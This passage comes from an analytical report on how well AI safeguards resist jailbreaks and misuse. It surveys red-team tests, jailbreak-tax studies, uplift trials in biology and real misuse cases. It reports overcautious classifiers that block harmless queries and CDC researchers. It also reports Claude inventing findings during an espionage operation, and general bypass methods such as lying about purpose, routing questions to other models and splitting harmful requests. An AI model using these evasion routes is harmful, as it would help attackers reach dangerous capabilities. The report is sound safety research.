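Some jailbreaks that got past the classifiers also made the model less capable, lowering Claude's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. That would weaken step 3, which assumes that anyone who bypasses the safeguards gets the model's full capability. But the loss varied between jailbreaks, and the UK institute's caused little loss of accuracy. Timm and colleagues also cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

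### Requests that classifiers block by mistake

Classifiers also block some legitimate questions. The first generation made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The second generation gave stronger protection, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries and added about 1% to computing costs.

Anthropic gave up some of that gain with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The model was much better at hacking than its predecessors, and the company set its classifiers to block more borderline requests. According to SecurityBrief UK, the classifiers can block a harmless prompt if it isn't clearly safe. On most of Anthropic's services, blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users usually still get an answer, but from a less capable model.

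Puresource News reported that at most 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered this switch. Some of those users presumably had ordinary questions. The 5% is not comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because it counts whole sessions and includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop. The blogger Zvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent him to the older model.

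These errors matter to the argument because a biologist whose questions all go to a weaker model has, in effect, lost the stronger one, much as if the developer had removed the capability. But access is easier to restore to selected users when the developer has blocked the knowledge than when it has removed it from the model. Anthropic offers vetted partners the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 shows that this arrangement was still in place in September.

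### Two accounts of Claude Fable 5

With safeguards off, Fable 5 produced a full working exploit in 88% of trials on a set of browser flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic therefore could not argue that the model was unable to help hackers, and relied on its safeguards instead. It commissioned several groups to attack them before release.

Anthropic reported that a contest amounting to roughly 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing the same document, pointed out that the UK institute had a jailbreak within hours and extended it within days. These accounts seem to conflict, but both are accurate because they concern different testers, targets and standards of success.

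| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
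| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one attack, about five on another | One advanced task and several simpler ones, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers | About 20 hours | No success on its one task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks |

The contestants spent most of the 1,000 hours attacking an older model with similar but not identical safeguards. They had no direct programming access to the model, so they could not automate their attacks on a large scale, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The UK institute attacked the safeguards Anthropic was about to launch, using both automated methods and cybersecurity experts.

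The institute's first jailbreak got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the institute's testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack by itself, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, and the institute had not achieved that when the model came out. Its first jailbreak might have qualified under a definition that required only answers to questions.

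The better definition depends on the harm. An attacker who wants an AI system to break into networks with little human help gets much less than the full capability from a jailbreak that fails partway through a long task. But for a dangerous person who needs expert advice, answers to single questions may be enough.

Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and to need updates if someone published a universal jailbreak. The institute's tests were still running at release, so they don't show how long the classifiers would have lasted. The institute warned against using the hours it spent to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks during the tests.

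The automated attacker gives a better comparison, since Anthropic ran it the same way against several models. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. 0DIN, an outside company that sells a tool for testing models, reports the same trend in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*. It counted 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because a US government order took the model offline before 0DIN had finished.

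A few days before that order, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said was a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic reviewed his examples and said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that getting past the model's refusals does not switch off the classifiers, which run separately. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the distinction between refusals and classifiers is sound and applies to many jailbreaks that people announce online. A screenshot of a model agreeing to a forbidden request shows that its refusal training failed, but it may not show whether the classifiers guarding the most dangerous subjects would fail too.

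### Covert tests by the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, describes the tests. GAO chose these four chatbots because they were the most used and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO asked two to help plan a bombing with mass casualties and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid.

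GAO counted a test as successful if the chatbot produced a feasible plan, and its staff checked feasibility through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Each of the four chatbots produced such a plan in under 12 hours. The chatbots refused requests or removed information, and the companies sometimes suspended accounts, but GAO's staff got around these safeguards with common methods.

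These results are compatible with FAR.AI's finding that some Claude and GPT models withstood every attack it tried. FAR.AI was looking for a method that works on dozens of requests without adjustment, whereas GAO's staff needed only one plan and could keep changing their approach for hours until they got it. A person who wants to commit one attack is in the same position as GAO's staff, so a series of narrow jailbreaks may work as well for them as a universal one.

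The tests are weaker evidence about the most catastrophic risks. Anthropic built its classifiers mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and later extended them to hacking, so they were largely not designed for conventional bombs or attacks on power lines. The UK institute's results suggest that jailbreaks on those topics would succeed quickly. GAO also acknowledges that the information in the plans was not new, and that the chatbots helped by assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. It did not compare its staff with people who had only a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate.

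GAO's staff did not announce themselves, so the companies could treat them like any other users. In at least some cases the companies noticed and suspended them, but the staff still finished within a day. Suspensions do little to hinder an attacker unless the company also checks identities, as in Greenblatt's plan.

### An expert's hours and an attacker's hours

Most of the people in these tests were specialists, and FAR.AI's results give a rough idea of how much their skill matters. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The UK institute's experts took seven hours to develop one attack, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one. That is plausible, but none of these programmes measured how long a beginner takes, so nobody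 can reliably estimate a beginner's time from the experts' hours.

Testers also usually work with permission, so a failed attempt wastes only a few minutes of their time. FAR.AI calculates its price by multiplying the cost of a query by the number of queries, and does not account for the risk of getting caught.

One can estimate how much this omission matters. With 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks, a person trying them on Grok 4.5 in random order would need about 16 tries on average to find one that works. At eight trial requests each, that comes to nearly 130 dangerous requests, and more if the jailbreak has to work in one particular domain. If monitors had a 5% chance of catching each request, as in Greenblatt's example, they would catch about 89% of such people before the search succeeded. Most of the other 11% would have found a working attack within their first few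 tries. So a jailbreak that costs $58 in computing could still be very risky to look for, but only if the company reads its logs and acts on them, and the person cannot just open another account.

Some differences between the tests and a real attack favour the attacker. The tests of Fable 5 lasted days or weeks, while someone planning a catastrophe may have months. Contest rules also prevented large-scale automation, and a criminal wouldn't be bound by them. Money is unlikely to stop an attacker either. Clymer and colleagues imagine a novice with a $30,000 budget, which is more than twice FAR.AI's minimum figure for breaking the best-defended models.

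Comparing time and money alone therefore doesn't refute step 2 of the argument. Seven hours, or even a week, is short compared with the months a serious attack would take. If safeguards keep determined people out, it is because those people lack the skill to find a jailbreak or because the company catches them while they search.

The need for skill protects a model only until someone shares a working attack. The UK institute succeeded in 10 minutes because the weakness was already public. A developer can make a known attack difficult again by changing the safeguards. Trajectory Labs had developed its attack on an earlier version of the Fable 5 safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the version Anthropic launched.

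## Controlled trials: how much a bypassed model helps an attacker

Red-team tests measure how hard it is to get forbidden answers out of a model, but step 3 of the argument is about how much those answers help an attacker. A jailbreak might make the model less capable, or the attacker might fail even with perfect answers. Researchers have studied the first possibility by testing jailbroken models, and the second by giving models to volunteers and comparing their work with that of people who had only the internet.

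### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model's answers are hard to judge. Only an expert can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and without a version of the model that never refuses, nobody can tell whether the jailbreak made the answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They first tested how well each model could do, then instructed or trained the models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers.

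They call the share of accuracy that a model loses the jailbreak tax:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy before.

The calculation covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of a set of school maths problems, but one jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced the same model's accuracy. Across all the tests, the relative loss of accuracy ranged from near zero to 92%, and an attack's success at getting past refusals did not predict how much accuracy the model lost.

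Refusing to do arithmetic is artificial, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested a commercial model's existing refusals. They reworded maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. They then compared its jailbroken answers with its answers to similar problems about unicorns and magic potions. Jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

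Earlier work found no sign that larger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, but later work at Anthropic found that more capable models do. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had built them to beat deployed safeguards. On average, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. A complicated jailbreak gives the model extra work before it can answer, and weaker models often fail at it.

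The two studies used different models and mostly different attacks, which may explain why they disagree. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten phrasings of each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a persistent attacker would.

An average over 28 jailbreaks can also understate the risk, because an attacker needs only the best one. Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its accuracy under the strongest attack in the set. That attack got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever got past the classifiers, and some that did reduced the model's capability by about a third. So an attacker without the resources to produce the strongest attack would still face a trade-off between getting past the classifiers and preserving the model's capability.

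The performance loss from jailbreaking also remains larger on work that takes a lot of reasoning. Across all five models, the average loss was 21.8% on the question set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. An attacker who wants the model to carry out long tasks may therefore lose more performance than one who wants answers to questions.

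The evidence from Zhu and colleagues covers only one company's models and harmless questions, but the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks also reduced accuracy only slightly. The claim that a bypass gives access to nearly the full capability looks correct for the best attacks on the best models, at least for answering questions.

### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

Researchers at FAR.AI have proposed a single number that combines what a model can do with how often it complies. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define it as follows:

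effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that it answers. A model scores zero if it refuses every request or gets every question wrong, however well it does on the other measure.

The team tested Llama 3 models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their refusal training. Accuracy in biology rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing refusal training hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%.

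At 95% compliance, the smallest model would score 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and the largest 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. At 5% compliance, they would score 0.03 and 0.04. Refusal training therefore makes a bigger difference as models get larger, while an unaltered model's score stays low. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

The unchanged accuracy supports step 3. But the compliance figures mean that refusal training removes nearly all of the capability available to someone who simply asks, and more of it in larger models. Whether attackers get past the refusals (step 2) determines which of the two scores describes the real risk.

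The measure is only a rough proxy. A model that guessed at random among four options and always complied would score 0.25, so a model with a low score may know nothing useful. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous questions as at the harmless ones in the test. The score also doesn't measure what a person could do with the model's answers.

### Early trials with written plans

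An uplift trial compares what one group of people can do with a model and the internet to what a control group can do with only the internet. If participants are assigned at random, differences in skill tend to even out between the groups, so any large gap in results is probably due to the model.

In an early trial of this kind, the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, either with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model from summer 2023. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 64% of the time. With so few teams, the trial could have reliably detected only a very large effect. RAND published the results in 2024, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier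 Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises them.

OpenAI published a study of biological threats in the same year. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) groups it with RAND's as research on written planning and finding information, not on laboratory work. Both studies tested models now more than two years old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

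By 2025 the results had begun to change. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's trial, Claude Opus 4 gave novices notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. This contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter protections, according to the paper. It also reports that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group that small, one or two unusually able people can change the result, so such studies give only a rough idea of an effect's size.

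### Larger trials at a desk

The UK AI Security Institute asked people without expertise to write instructions for a virology experiment. Compared with a group that had only the internet, those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

When the odds of success are 4.7 times as high, the success rate rises by a smaller factor, which depends on the starting rate. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34% in the group with AI. If 40% had succeeded, it would mean 76%. Both gains are large, though the second is less than a doubling.

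Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, all doable at a computer. Ten participants had backgrounds such as English or film and did many tasks, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each worked either only with models or only without them, usually on a single task. Participants with AI access could use several leading models from mid-2025 and had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

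Models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper's abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is again an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and expert virologists without AI 22.2%. The comparison with experts favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30.

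Participants used models with their usual safeguards, and according to the abstract, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. This figure, one of the most quoted results, comes from notes that participants wrote after each task, answering questions about what had helped or frustrated them. An AI system searched the notes for signs of trouble with refusals or filters and found none for 89.6% of the participants who had used models. None of the questions mentioned safeguards, so the figure counts everyone who didn't bring up the subject as having had little difficulty.

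The scores are better evidence than the notes, because accuracy could hardly have tripled if safeguards had blocked most of the useful answers. Evidently, novices could still get a lot of help with problems of this kind despite the safeguards in place in mid-2025. However, many of the problems concerned ordinary laboratory skills, which a developer may not intend to block. When the team gave the most sensitive task, a long virology exercise, to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of it.

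Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might delay attackers more than refusals do, because a person who gets a refusal knows to try another way. Such answers would also mislead honest researchers, so a developer could use them only when it was very sure of a user's intentions.

Amazon ran the newest and largest of these trials, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. About 530 people with little or no relevant training wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some used only a search engine, some used a pre-release Amazon model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which people had used the model.

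Amazon called uplift material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans that people wrote from scratch and for plans that they revised. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. The model may still have helped in the other domains, since each group had only about 45 people per domain and a moderate improvement could have missed the standard.

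Experts rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases they assessed, but the chemical plans made with its help did not show material uplift. This may be partly because the control group could find much of the same information with a search engine.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of these trials ended with a document or an answer on a screen. Hong and colleagues instead put 153 novices into a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Their five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and how to use AI models, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

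The trial randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI. The control group of 76 had search engines, videos and textbooks. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what a person gains after a successful jailbreak. However, switching off classifiers does not remove refusal training. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

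Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This is no evidence of uplift and only weak evidence against it. The team had expected about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

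Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the team divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them.

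Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main comparison. It still suggests that a fivefold or tenfold improvement per task is unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

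The UK AI Security Institute reports more worrying results from its own laboratory studies. It says that novices can succeed at hard tasks when they have a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it has published no figures for a control group, and the link between use and success may arise because keen participants both use the model more and work harder. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

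### Why desk work and laboratory work give different answers

This table puts the results on a single scale to make them easier to compare. The odds ratios in the last two rows are calculated from the laboratory trial's counts.

| Trial | Task | Odds of success with AI, relative to the internet alone | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Writing feasible laboratory instructions | 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |
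| Zhang and colleagues | Solving biology problems at a computer | 4.2 | 2.6 to 6.9 |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells in a laboratory | 1.8 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.0 |

A model can do computer-based tasks itself, but laboratory work still requires someone to handle the cells. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. The novices were partly passing on the models' answers, and not always the best ones.

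Much of that skill is hard to put into words. A novice has to learn what healthy cells look like and how to avoid contaminating them, and a demonstration may teach this better than text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. AI may be catching up. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models first beat experts at solving laboratory problems from photographs in mid-2025, while the trial was running, but 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture.

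Novices also find it hard to tell when a model is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, mistakes an expert might have noticed. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the control group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

A model helps partly by finding and condensing information quickly, so eight weeks gives people without one a chance to catch up. In the computer-based trial's long virology exercise, both groups received the key scientific paper, and the AI group no longer had an advantage. It scored 53% and the control group scored 58%, which is not a significant difference.

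Finally, a laboratory trial may fail to detect real uplift when few people succeed. Suppose that a model raises a novice's chance of having a correct plan from 5% to 17%, and that one in ten people with a correct plan can carry it out. The success rate then more than triples, from 0.5% to 1.7%, but in a trial with 75 people per group, that would usually mean no successes without the model and one or two with it.

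The laboratory trial also left out some obstacles an attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and the models they used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### When safeguards matter

How much a safeguard can achieve depends on how much the model would help an attacker. Suppose that an attacker without AI would succeed once in 1,000 attempts. If a model multiplies that chance by 1.4, even a perfect safeguard can only reduce successes per 1,000 attempts from 1.4 to 1. If a model multiplies the chance by ten, a safeguard that keeps out half of all attackers reduces successes from 10 to 5.5, preventing about eleven times as many as the perfect safeguard did.

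If uplift is small, step 4 of the argument is nearly true, though jailbreaks aren't the reason. Refusals hardly lower catastrophic risk because the model could give attackers little help anyway, and the developer can make an inability argument without removing anything. If uplift is large, jailbreaks matter, but so does every attacker whom the safeguards stop or delay. Showing that refusal training is irrelevant would then require evidence that it stops almost nobody who could cause a catastrophe with the model's help.

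In the trials, novices got large uplift on written work. For laboratory work, the best evidence suggests that uplift in mid-2025 was modest, with a wide margin of error. A developer whose models have improved since then can't assume that it is still modest.

Of these trials, only Amazon's also tested whether safeguards reduce uplift. After finding material uplift in the radiological domain, the company gave the model more refusal training on the relevant requests and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest. This is some evidence that refusal training and filters together can remove uplift for non-experts, although it does not show how much each contributed. The retest also provides little evidence about an attacker who already has a working universal jailbreak.

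Even strong safeguards cannot prevent all uplift. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can also gather help by asking separate questions that look harmless, and that the most cautious models refuse these less often than openly harmful ones.

The larger trials also provide little evidence about attackers with scientific training. A trained biologist needs less help but can ask better questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the instructions. Hong and colleagues point to recent projects in which AI sped up the work of experienced researchers, which suggests that uplift could be greater for them than for novices. If so, these trials did not test the people whom a jailbreak would help most.

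## Records of real misuse

The uplift trials measured what volunteers could do with a model. Step 2 of the argument is that safeguards will not keep out people who want to do serious harm. AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned, press investigations and interviews with former terrorists give some evidence of what such people do after a model refuses them.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

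In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

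Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators got around this by deceiving it about the purpose of the work. Anthropic does not report how long this took or how often Claude refused first. The attack went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it. At its peak, the operators' system sent thousands of requests, several per second, which Anthropic takes as proof that Claude was working largely on its own. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

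Step 2 holds in this case, since refusal training did not keep out a well-funded state group. Monitoring ended the group's use of those accounts, but by then the group had stolen data from some victims. Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams lasting access to victims' networks, which banning a Claude account cannot undo. Greenblatt's calculation assumes that an attacker gains little until the last query, so catching them any time before then is enough. That may be roughly true of building a weapon, but a hacker can do damage at every stage.

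Claude's mistakes also hindered the group. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic nevertheless called the operation the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. Outsiders can do little to verify that description because the company named no victims and published no technical traces of the attack.

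Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including individuals without state backing.

### Five biology cases

The September 2026 report also describes five cases of biological research that Anthropic considered potentially dangerous. The company withheld the names of countries and institutions. In all five cases, the users had hidden their location to get around Anthropic's ban on customers in certain regions.

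| Research | What the safeguards did | What Claude supplied | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A classifier blocked all the requests for help with a grant application | Later, editing of the project's research papers | Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Classifiers kept the work off the stronger models | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing, from two weak models | Anthropic banned the user |
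| How the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | Nothing | A complete grant application in about an hour, from the much stronger Opus 5 | Anthropic traced the account to a network of resellers and banned it |
| Cataloguing and optimising venom toxins, with medical aims | Very little | Help building the catalogue and the design software | Anthropic banned the account for hiding its location |
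| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Very little | Design work, and progress reports that were vague at the user's request | Anthropic banned the accounts for hiding their location |

The chikungunya case is the most informative about refusals. The classifier had already stopped the requests, but the application described work at a military institute, and that combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate. It found a platform through which dozens of life scientists bought access to American models. Its developers knew their customers disliked being blocked, so they had built a mechanism to send sensitive questions to a competitor's model. After the bans, they routed biology questions to more permissive models from the start. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

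In the last three cases, the classifiers mostly let the work through by design. Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were specialists studying subjects with ordinary medical uses. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't judge intent in such research and that it should offer the strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about context, but Anthropic draws a different lesson from it.

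People can disagree about how alarming these cases are. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Outside experts disagree about the wider danger. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. Some scientists quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* cautioned that making a viable virus still takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated practice.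 Their caution applies least to the people in Anthropic's cases, who were working scientists, some of whom apparently had laboratories.

### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and pathogens

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. The number of these questions rose after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons.

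ChatGPT answered at least some of these people. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) recounts that biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not inform the authorities. It says it refers cases to the police when it considers the danger credible and real.

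Pearl does not mention anyone needing a jailbreak. If these users simply asked, refusal training failed to turn away people who made no effort to get around it, which even its critics expect it to do. Monitoring found the users, but only after some had received answers.

OpenAI's choices may have contributed to this failure. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays the Journal's finding that executives worried about blocking health researchers and told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often. That worry has some basis, since Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Constantin (2026) in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.

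Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. The experts who reviewed the exchanges were evidently more worried, but making a weapon that could kill thousands takes much more than an accurate answer about a poison. It is also unclear how many of the users meant any harm.

Banning dangerous users from a chatbot doesn't remove their intention to do harm. AI Productivity, a technology website, reports that OpenAI flagged and banned the account of the main suspect in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting months before the attack, but did not tell the police. Eight people died in the shooting, which took place in Canada in February 2026. A shooter doesn't need a chatbot's help, so better refusals would probably not have prevented the attack, though a call to the police might have.

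### Chatbots in the hands of terrorist groups

The fullest account of how a terrorist organisation uses AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, both factions set up AI units and used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They sought help with planning attacks, building explosives, maintaining weapons and avoiding detection. The Islamic State has reportedly offered training in jailbreaks since 2023, and its envoys taught Boko Haram's commanders how to get past the chatbots' safeguards.

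This is the best evidence for step 2, and it shows that jailbreaks can spread by teaching. But in a passage quoted by ADF Magazine, Juelich writes more narrowly that users "have successfully circumvented some safeguards". Most of what they wanted concerned conventional weapons, and companies have much weaker safeguards for these than for biology. The interviews can't show whether the same training would have defeated the classifiers that guard biological questions.

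Juelich learned all this from people who had left the group, not from a company that had caught them. Former members' memories are less exact than logs, but they include activity that the companies may have missed.

Her findings have drawn two kinds of reaction, and both may be right, because a group can adopt a tool eagerly and gain little from it. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* contrasts her findings with the prevailing view that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI. Pearl doubts that the group gained much from it. In the best-known example, fighters used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. Pearl accepts that they may have used the technique in a successful attack, but says a good book on motocross would probably have helped as much.

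The monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism (2026) has counted more than 30 public cases in which an AI system was used as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, or roughly two per case. The count does not establish that anyone died because of the AI's help, and the average is typical of attacks with guns, knives and ordinary bombs. None of these cases is catastrophic misuse in the sense relevant to the argument. More worryingly, some of Juelich's interviewees said Boko Haram had once considered mass-casualty weapons.

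### What people did after a refusal

None of the cases described here ended with a model refusing and the person giving up, partly because investigators don't write up such cases. Someone who gives up after one refusal leaves only a single blocked request, which looks much like a student's careless question.

Several people kept going after safeguards blocked their requests. The clearest example in Anthropic's September report is a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that ran without Claude. The blocks presumably slowed the group, but Anthropic does not estimate by how much.

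Others switched to a different model. How much that reduces the danger depends on how much worse the other model is, so an estimate of risk has to include that difference. The bird flu researcher ended up using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judges gave mostly clerical help, far less than a stronger model could have given. The chikungunya platform sent its users to a competitor, whose model may have been nearly as good, in which case refusing them achieved little.

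Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable and most heavily protected models. This is weak evidence that the safeguards drove hackers back to older models, because the report covers activity from December 2025 onwards and the general public had access to Fable 5 only from June 2026.

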